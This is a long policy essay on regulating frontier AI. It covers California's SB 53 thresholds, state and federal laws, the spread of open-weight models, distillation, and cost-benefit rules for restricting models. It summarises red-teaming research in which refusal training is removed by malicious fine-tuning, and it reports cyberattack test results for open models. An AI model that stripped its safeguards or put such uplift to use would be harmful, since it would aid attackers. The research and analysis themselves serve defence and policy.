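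Outsiders can't easily tell which models SB 53 covers. The law does not require developers to publish how much computation they used, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. The attorney general might therefore investigate a model that everyone assumes the law covers and find that it doesn't.

Forecasters expected nearly the opposite problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, which suggested that regulators might have too many to watch. Developers may still produce that many, but counting large models doesn't help much if important new abilities appear in smaller ones.

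OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits using a different measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A law could also use this measure, but Kaplan points out that it excludes reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at tasks such as writing code. In that respect, it would be a worse trigger for rules on cyber misuse than SB 53's count of operations.

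In its first review, the Department of Technology could recommend that the law also count as a frontier model any large developer's model that reaches a dangerous-capability threshold in the developer's own framework, however little computation it took to train. The law would then cover Claude Opus 5.5 regardless of its size, because Anthropic treats the model as having reached its lower biological weapons threshold. Companies might respond by rating their models less cautiously, so someone outside the company should check the ratings.

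### New York and the federal government

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The version legislators passed that June was closer to SB 1047 because it barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, with published frameworks and the same $500 million revenue test. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects, since developers must report incidents within 72 hours, repeat violations can cost $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the companies. The law takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois as a third state with a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

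Federal politicians have tried several times to override such laws. One budget bill included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

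The latest attempt is a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it when California's legislators opened their new session in December with a set of stricter AI bills. If Congress passed the draft as written, it could conflict with California's plans for mandatory testing and limits on development. The unfair competition law behind the suit against OpenAI would probably survive, because it applies to every kind of business.

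## Open-weight models and the spread of capability

Regulators in Brussels, California and Washington mostly deal with developers that can still change a model after launch. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched the model off and later restored it with a stronger filter. A developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which limits how long restricting a leading model can keep its abilities scarce.

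### What a developer gives up

Once people download a model's weights, the developer can't delete the copies. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that users can share the copies freely, remove the safeguards and run the model on private systems that nobody else can see.

Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's own computers, so they don't cover copies that people run themselves. Vetted access fails too, because nobody has to apply. Refusal training stays in the model, but users can reverse it with some further training. If the developer discovers a dangerous weakness, it can publish a corrected version, but a criminal will keep the old one.

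A developer can release a model in stages before publishing its weights. The Chinese company Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). By late October, the model was openly available, and the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model.

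Because publication is permanent, tests beforehand need to cover what the model could become after someone retrains it.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Other developers had typically reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of how a modified copy would behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

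The researchers assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another to solve 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

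The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored about the same as o3 in tests by SecureBio, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model.

The hacking version hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The researchers mostly blamed general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up on good approaches too soon. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of some open-source code, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract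 attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level for biology or cyber capability even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI judged the marginal risk to be small.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same malicious training, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small and their tools basic, and an attacker has years to find better methods. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could bring open models to the High or Critical level even if no single release stands out. Koessler and colleagues identified the same problem with baselines that rise over time.

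Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that remains in place after a model's weights are released. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology data sets it used for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as they would have expected without the cut.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the best open-weight model in the world. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, ahead of OpenAI's Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%).

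Moonshot also tried to limit the model's hacking skill by removing cyber material from its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

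The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Much of a model's hacking skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. An attacker might also regain some of the lost skill by training the model on hacking material again.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). This limit rises whenever a competitor releases a better closed model, so Moonshot could publish a model as capable as Astra next year and still keep to its aim.

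In December the UK AI Security Institute compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated company networks. It turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but did not need to change Kimi, because Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks. The table combines results from Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, and Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

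| Simulated network | Complete attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro | Complete attacks by Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections, attacker already inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version with patched machines, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

There were too few attempts to establish which model is better. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. If the failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on the first network, which is still very cheap. But nobody was defending any of the networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers had also planted a route through the first two networks. The results are therefore most worrying for organisations that neglect basic security and don't monitor their networks.

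Much less public evidence exists on biology. The institute's comparison covered only hacking, and a model's hacking score is weak evidence of how well it could guide someone through laboratory work. The gpt-oss tests are more informative about biology, but they used models that were more than a year old by then.

### How far behind are open models?

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. This fits the earlier estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag in July 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

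Other measurements differ somewhat. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applies a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, to GLM-5.3. In April, the American testing centre CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but it measured several kinds of ability, not just hacking.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. If open models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, one should match Astra between January and April 2027. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to catch up in 2027 with the best closed models of late 2026. Anyone could then download a model with the cyber abilities that OpenAI rated Critical.

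Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large to run on a home computer. Its parameters, about 3 trillion in all, would take up 1.5 terabytes even if each were compressed to half a byte, so most users would rent computing power or pay a company that hosts the model. Smaller models reach similar capabilities later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

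### The access effect and the performance effect

The efficiency gains that weaken the EU's compute threshold also help abilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects. Through the access effect, more people and companies can afford to reach a given level of ability. Through the performance effect, everyone gets more from the same budget, so those who spend the most reach new abilities first.

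Suppose a large company is the first to train a model that can break into a certain kind of system. Later, training becomes efficient enough for a company with a moderate budget to train one too, though by then the large company's models are well beyond that ability. If the second company publishes its model's weights, everybody else gets the ability without training anything, and pays only to run the model.

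The cost of running AI models is also falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents, 750 times less.

A project that needed a million answers of this quality would have cost $300,000 at the start of 2025 and $400 by the middle of 2026. The access effect is that many individuals could then afford a project that only an organisation could easily have paid for before. The performance effect is that an organisation that still had $300,000 could buy 750 million such answers, or use a more expensive model to attempt much harder problems.

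The science test is an extreme case. Across different tests, Epoch AI finds an average 13-fold fall each year, which would reduce the cost of the $300,000 project to about $6,400 after 18 months. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Even a threefold annual fall would bring the project's cost below $4,000 after four years.

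Restricting the leading models therefore delays the spread of an ability but doesn't prevent it. The performance effect allows the kind of head start that Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders.

### Distillation

Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This takes many outputs but no access to the stronger model's weights, so some of a closed model's abilities can spread even if its weights are perfectly secure.

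In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

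Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials in July. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

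This disagreement matters for policy. If distillation is the main cause, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking accounts that collect answers in bulk. Blocking those accounts would gain little time if Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research.

In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. Closed models refuse many requests for exploits, so a company that trained on their answers would have had few good examples to copy. But K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 only three months later, so if refusals did hold back Moonshot, K3's developer, they didn't do so for long.

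### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments should make good use of the delay before dangerous abilities spread, instead of trying to stop them from spreading at all. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian. As an ability gets cheaper, a government that wanted to keep it scarce would have to watch ever more companies and eventually individuals.

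Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer", which the page for her interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* defines as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and the point when it becomes widely accessible.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for deciding how to use that time. They distinguish measures that change what AI models can do, or who has them, from measures that reduce the harm a given ability causes. They divide the second group into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. They call a society's capacity to adapt in these ways "resilience" and see adaptation as a complement to controls on the models.

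If a water company expects attackers to get a model like Mythos 5, police and cloud providers can help it avoid attacks by making it riskier to rent computers for hacking. The company can defend itself by patching its software and disconnecting its pump controls from the internet. To limit the damage from a successful attack, it can keep offline backups and train staff to run the pumps by hand. Backups and manual operation work even when the attack exploits a previously unknown flaw.

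The company would need to start early. Suppose its software supplier takes three weeks to find the flaws using a restricted model and five weeks to write and test fixes. The company then needs ten weeks to install the fixes without interrupting the water supply. The work takes 18 weeks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about 19 weeks after Mythos 5. If the supplier had to wait a month for access to the restricted model, the company would finish about three weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release.

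The backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing suggests that defenders are not using the adaptation buffer well enough. The buffer also helps only the people who know it has begun. In April, Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, so water companies and hospitals could begin to prepare even without access to it. If a developer or government had kept these capabilities secret, most defenders might have learned of the danger only when an open model caught up.

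Five months is also much too short to prepare a health system for new biological threats, so the case for keeping a dangerous ability out of open models is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

### The case for openness

Moonshot argues that open models improve security because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital that isn't on Anthropic's list of partners can download Kimi, search its own code without asking anyone, and keep its patient records on its own computers. A foreign government also can't suddenly cut off the hospital's access, the way the US government cut off users of Fable 5.

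These are real benefits, but as with Project Glasswing, a hospital that finds flaws still needs someone to repair them.

Open weights are also valuable for research. Outside scientists can study how a model works, retrain it and publish awkward results without the developer's permission. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists safety research among the benefits of open models, along with private hosting, open collaboration and tailoring a model to a task. However, much of this research would work nearly as well on a model a year behind the frontier, so it is a better reason to have good open models than to publish the strongest one immediately.

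Open models also give customers an alternative to a few powerful companies. Williams (2026) suggests in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States has bet on frontier models and may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. If it stopped its companies from publishing weights, many users would probably switch to Chinese models, and American regulators would have even less influence over the safeguards.

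But China's government also worries about hacking. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for comment. If the final rules cover published weights, Chinese companies may have to hold back their most capable models too.

Developers can also defend publishing a model by arguing that it adds little marginal risk. On Moonshot's exploit test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash model scored 85.7%, slightly more than Kimi's 81%. If that test is a fair guide, Kimi added little to what attackers could already download. But DeepSeek could cite Kimi to make the same argument for its next model, unless both companies measured marginal risk against a fixed baseline.

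Critics of strict controls also point to the effort they require. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear non-proliferation has required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Non-proliferation has been at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Downloaded models have no such bottleneck because anyone can copy them.

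Regulation is easier before publication, because only a few companies can train a model as large as Kimi, and they need big data centres to do it. A government could require them to offer each new model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. Moonshot planned to wait only 12 days. The UK institute published its comparison on 8 December, more than a month after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights and too late to affect that decision. If Moonshot had waited six months, testers would have had time to report, and defenders would have had more than ten months after the launch of Mythos 5 to prepare, instead of about five. However, one developer that published early would end the delay for everyone, so the rule would work only if the United States and China both enforced it.

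## Arguments for and against regulating before harm

A government that made developers wait before publishing a model's weights would impose a definite cost to prevent a harm that might never happen. All pre-emptive regulation has this difficulty. The argument for doing it anyway has four premises:

- Some misuse would do severe damage that nobody could reverse.
- Testers can measure a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to do harm.
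- A rule that applies only above a threshold costs little until a model reaches it.
- Governments take longer to build institutions than companies take to build models.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential case for regulating before harm occurs. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that abilities spread quickly. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have the power to enforce compliance. The 24 writers included people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which the rules would have covered. They also acknowledged that such rules could come too early or favour established companies.

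### Severe and irreversible harm

Most law applies only after harm has occurred. A driver who causes an accident has to pay for it, and the prospect of paying makes other drivers more careful. This works badly when the damage exceeds what the responsible company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion whose model helped cause $500 billion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of lawsuits would give it too little reason to be careful. Waiting for harm also works badly when a release is irreversible, since nobody can recall a released virus or a downloaded model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in AI regulation.

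Sceptics answer that catastrophes are easy to imagine, and that restricting every technology that could conceivably cause one would mean losing many useful technologies. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared mass-produced propaganda, but its monitoring of online forums found people discussing misuse but no actual misuse.

The case for regulating before harm is more convincing when someone can trace a specific route from the model to the damage. It is strong for help with making a pandemic pathogen, because a single success could cause a pandemic. It is weaker for fake news articles and small frauds, because officials can study the early cases and tighten the rules before most of the damage occurs. The Grok images fell between these cases. No single picture was a catastrophe, but victims couldn't undo the humiliation, and much of the harm happened within days.

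### Measuring danger in advance

Ziosi and colleagues write that the field has no stable scientific consensus. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. Britain's AI Security Institute adds in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk.

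The accuracy a test needs depends on what happens to the models that fail it. Suppose developers build 200 models, of which ten are dangerous, and a test flags nine of the dangerous models and 19 of the 190 harmless ones. Only about a third of the 28 flagged models are dangerous, so banning them all would be a bad policy. But it could be reasonable to require more tests and a temporary filter for all 28, because mistakes would do little harm and be easy to correct. Imperfect tests can therefore support early rules, as long as the first response is mild.

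### The cost of a conditional rule

Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments cost little more than testing if dangerous models never arrive, but under a law, companies also have to hire lawyers, keep records and guess how officials will interpret unclear words, even when no model reaches the law's threshold. Much of this cost is the same for companies of any size. Spending $5 million a year on compliance takes 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but half at one with $10 million.

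The cost also rises with the number of governments that write rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework would help only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A revenue threshold like California's addresses the complaint about small companies, but not the one about a patchwork. But in a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

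A conditional rule may also impose little burden because it doesn't bind anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that developers' frameworks use discretionary wording, leave it unclear who decides, and mostly lack independent oversight. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposes holding every covered developer's framework to minimum federal standards. These standards would burden companies more than promises they can rewrite, but would also make the rule more likely to work when a model reaches the threshold.

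### The time institutions need

A regulator needs staff who understand the models, legal authority to access them and secure computers to test them on. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models until August 2026. Khan (2026) finds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that key requirements in the federal blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 depend on testing methods and qualified assessors that don't exist yet and would also take years to develop.

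AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. A government that started hiring only after an attack would be preparing for models that were already out of date.

However, an institution built early may prepare for the wrong danger. The EU's compute threshold, for example, began to become less useful within a few years. An agency can also become attached to its original mission, or too friendly with the companies it regulates. These are good reasons for caution in writing detailed rules early, but they apply less to building the capacity to test models. Skilled testers and a secure laboratory would be useful under almost any rule, and test results might show that a rule is unnecessary.

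### How much evidence to demand

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that evidence should guide AI rules and that governments should help produce it. Its recommendations include encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They set out 15 goals for policies to help people find and study risks, such as independent assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

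The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both argue that the law should make companies disclose what they know. A duty to disclose needs less justification than a ban because it is less burdensome and produces the evidence for deciding whether a ban is necessary. The papers disagree more about what to do until that evidence is available. A company that holds most of the evidence, and can block a rule by saying the evidence is incomplete, has a reason not to look very hard for more.

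### A simple decision rule

A restriction is worth having if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. Let *C* be its cost, *H* the size of the harm, *e* the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and *p* the probability that the harm happens without it. The restriction prevents expected harm of *p* × *e* × *H*, so it pays when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *H*)

Suppose a restriction costs $2 billion and would prevent half the damage from a $500 billion disaster. It pays if the probability of the disaster is above 0.8% (2 ÷ 250). A government could therefore be justified in acting even when the chance of disaster is below 1%, just as people sensibly insure their homes against unlikely fires.

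The result depends heavily on how well the restriction works. If attackers could use a similar open-weight model instead, the restriction might prevent only 5% of the harm, and the probability would have to be above 8%. A large possible disaster is therefore not enough to justify a restriction that is easy to get around.

### What the rule leaves out

Suppose one adviser puts the probability of the disaster at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%. The ordinary average is 2.55%, which is above the 0.8% threshold at which the restriction becomes worth its cost. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 0.71%, which is below the threshold. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. But officials who reject all the estimates still have to choose. If they accept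 the other figures and refuse the restriction because of its cost, they are acting as if the probability were below 0.8%.

The $2 billion might cover only the developer's costs and leave out benefits lost by others. If the restriction also keeps the model from software maintainers who would have used it to prevent $3 billion of damage from cyberattacks, the full cost is $5 billion and the required probability rises to 2%. If it also delays by six months a medicine that would have saved 1,000 lives a year, 500 more people die. Valuing each life at $10 million adds another $5 billion and raises the required probability to 4%. Vetted access can avoid some of these losses, but only for people who pass the vetting.

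The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the people making the decision may count only some of them. The developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that in the disaster, so for it the restriction is worthwhile only if the probability is above 8%. A government may have a similar bias. If only a fifth of the damage would fall inside its borders, the restriction would serve its own country's interest only if the probability were above 4%. Both would therefore accept risks that are too high for the world as a whole.

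**The value of waiting.** The formula also treats the decision as final, although officials can often learn more and decide again. Suppose the restriction in the first example would last five years, with its cost and the risk spread evenly over that time. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. The probability of disaster is 8% if it is dangerous and zero if it is not, so the overall probability is 0.8%, the break-even point. A trial that would show with certainty whether the model is dangerous would take six months.

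| Choice | Expected cost | Expected harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict the model | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Restrict it for all five years | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0 |
| Allow it during the trial, then restrict it if dangerous | $0.18 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.62 billion |
| Restrict it during the trial, then free it if harmless | $0.38 billion | $2 billion | $1.62 billion |

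The information is worth $1.62 billion, while the Boston biology trial cost $1.9 million. Real trials are imperfect, but even one that missed half of the dangerous models would be worth $810 million here.

The last two choices are equally good only if the restriction still works after the trial. If the developer publishes the model's weights on the first day, restricting the model six months later may prevent nothing, while restricting it during the trial would still gain $1.62 billion. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait if a government can correct its decision later, but a reason to restrict the model temporarily if it can't.

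### Restricting access or building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should focus on resilience, including to harm nobody predicted. They think that trying to keep AI from people who would misuse it is unlikely to work and would concentrate power in a few companies. A society that relied on such controls would also be poorly protected if they failed.

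They also doubt that a model can reliably recognise misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords). An email filter or web browser is better placed to catch the fraud because it can check the sender and the link. McKinney and Python (2026) take a similar view in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They note that long-established security practices exist for the kinds of breach AI has recently caused.

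Under the decision rule, spending on resilience can be justified without first agreeing on the probability of an AI disaster, because it also reduces ordinary harm. Suppose a country spends $2 billion on backups and faster patching, which prevent a quarter of the $10 billion it would otherwise lose to ordinary cybercrime. The country saves $2.5 billion, more than it spent, even if no AI disaster ever happens.

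But resilience takes time to build, and some harms are hard to defend against. A hospital can restore its computers from a backup, but deaths that occur before a vaccine is ready can't be reversed. Restrictions on access can also allow time for other defences, as in the adaptation approach that Toner favours, though that time is wasted if the government fails to repair anything. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when advances in AI may favour people who protect computers.

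### Proposals from late 2026

By December 2026, support for compulsory testing had spread to some of the largest companies. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release. It also proposes that legislators authorise a series of increasingly strict responses in advance. Officials could start by demanding information, tests or safeguards, then limit a developer's access to computing power if necessary. This fits the earlier point about false alarms, because officials could respond mildly to weak evidence. Microsoft also wants companies that sell large amounts of computing power, including itself, to check who their customers are.

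OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes a federal framework. The second part says governments should agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as models improve. It calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, and for security requirements for developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users.

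*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal, would go further. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Government examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in AI for defence could be liable for the resulting harm.

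The proposal compares its scale to those for nuclear facilities and dangerous organisms. But a model, unlike a kilogram of plutonium, can become more dangerous when someone writes better software for it. Examiners would need to reassess a model when its tools or users changed, and the proposal sets no timetable for that. Six months is also very little time for agencies to define levels that researchers have not agreed on.

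Congress had more detailed options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Government, along with companies and outside assessors | Graduated powers that legislators approve in advance |
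| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | Common hazard scale within six months |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards and limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

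Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The delay gives the regulator time to prepare but leaves emergency orders as the main tool until then. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that would have combined a power to block models with a ban on state AI laws.

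Britain had not settled the question either. The AI Security Institute said in October that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers and wanted to work with them on best practice, which could later inform formal standards. A month later, the Commons committee's list of gaps included the lack of legal powers to access models or stop them. Voluntary practice can give regulators tested measures to turn into law, but no authority over a company that refuses to take part.

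### Designs that make mistakes cheaper

A government can err by restricting a harmless model or by allowing a dangerous one. Well-designed regulation can reduce the harm from either mistake.

An expiry date limits the damage from a bad restriction, because officials have to justify keeping it. It suits emergency orders such as the June export controls on Anthropic. It is riskier for safety rules meant to be permanent, because a useful rule can lapse if legislators are busy or divided. If a rule has an 80% chance of renewal each time, it has about a 51% chance of surviving three renewals (0.8³). One solution is to let individual restrictions expire but keep the regulator and its powers in place.

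A scheduled review avoids that danger because the rule continues unless someone changes it. But McCray and colleagues found that an agency can hold a review without learning anything, or not hold it at all. To tie each review to new evidence, the law could fund a laboratory trial and require the results before the review begins. It could also require an early review after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in test scores.

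Appeals help correct individual decisions. The restriction should usually stay in force during an appeal, since access to a model can be restored if the appeal succeeds, but weights published in the meantime can't be recalled if it fails. The panel would then need a short deadline, perhaps ten days, so that a company with a good case did not lose months of sales. It would also need a published standard, because a company can't show that it met criteria it hasn't been told. ARI complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

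Independent testing reduces both kinds of mistake, as long as the testers have no stake in the result. That is hard to ensure when a company picks and pays its own testers, or when government testers report to the White House. In a hypothetical federal testing program, ARI separates the examiners who work inside a company from the specialists who test its models. The specialists come from a national laboratory and test for the same kind of danger at every company. They start when the developer gives notice, 45 days before it uses a new model internally. Because they test many companies' models, they can compare them and have less reason to become attached to any one developer.

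Rules for loosening restrictions get less attention than rules for tightening them. OpenAI writes of strengthening rules as capabilities evolve, and the hazard-scale proposal describes no way for a model to move down a level. Yet a restriction can become pointless. Under the decision rule, its value falls when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, because it then prevents a smaller share of the harm. Its value also falls when defenders have repaired the systems at risk, or when a good trial finds that the model gives little uplift.

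A regulator could publish these as conditions for lifting a restriction, but the first could set a baseline that rises with every competitor's release. The regulator could require an outside tester to confirm that the same ability was already widely available, and keep the safeguards that still worked, such as closing the accounts of known criminals. It should also have to answer requests to loosen a rule by a fixed date. Officials get blamed for failing to prevent an attack but rarely for delaying a medicine, so without a deadline they would have little reason to lift a restriction that no longer helped.
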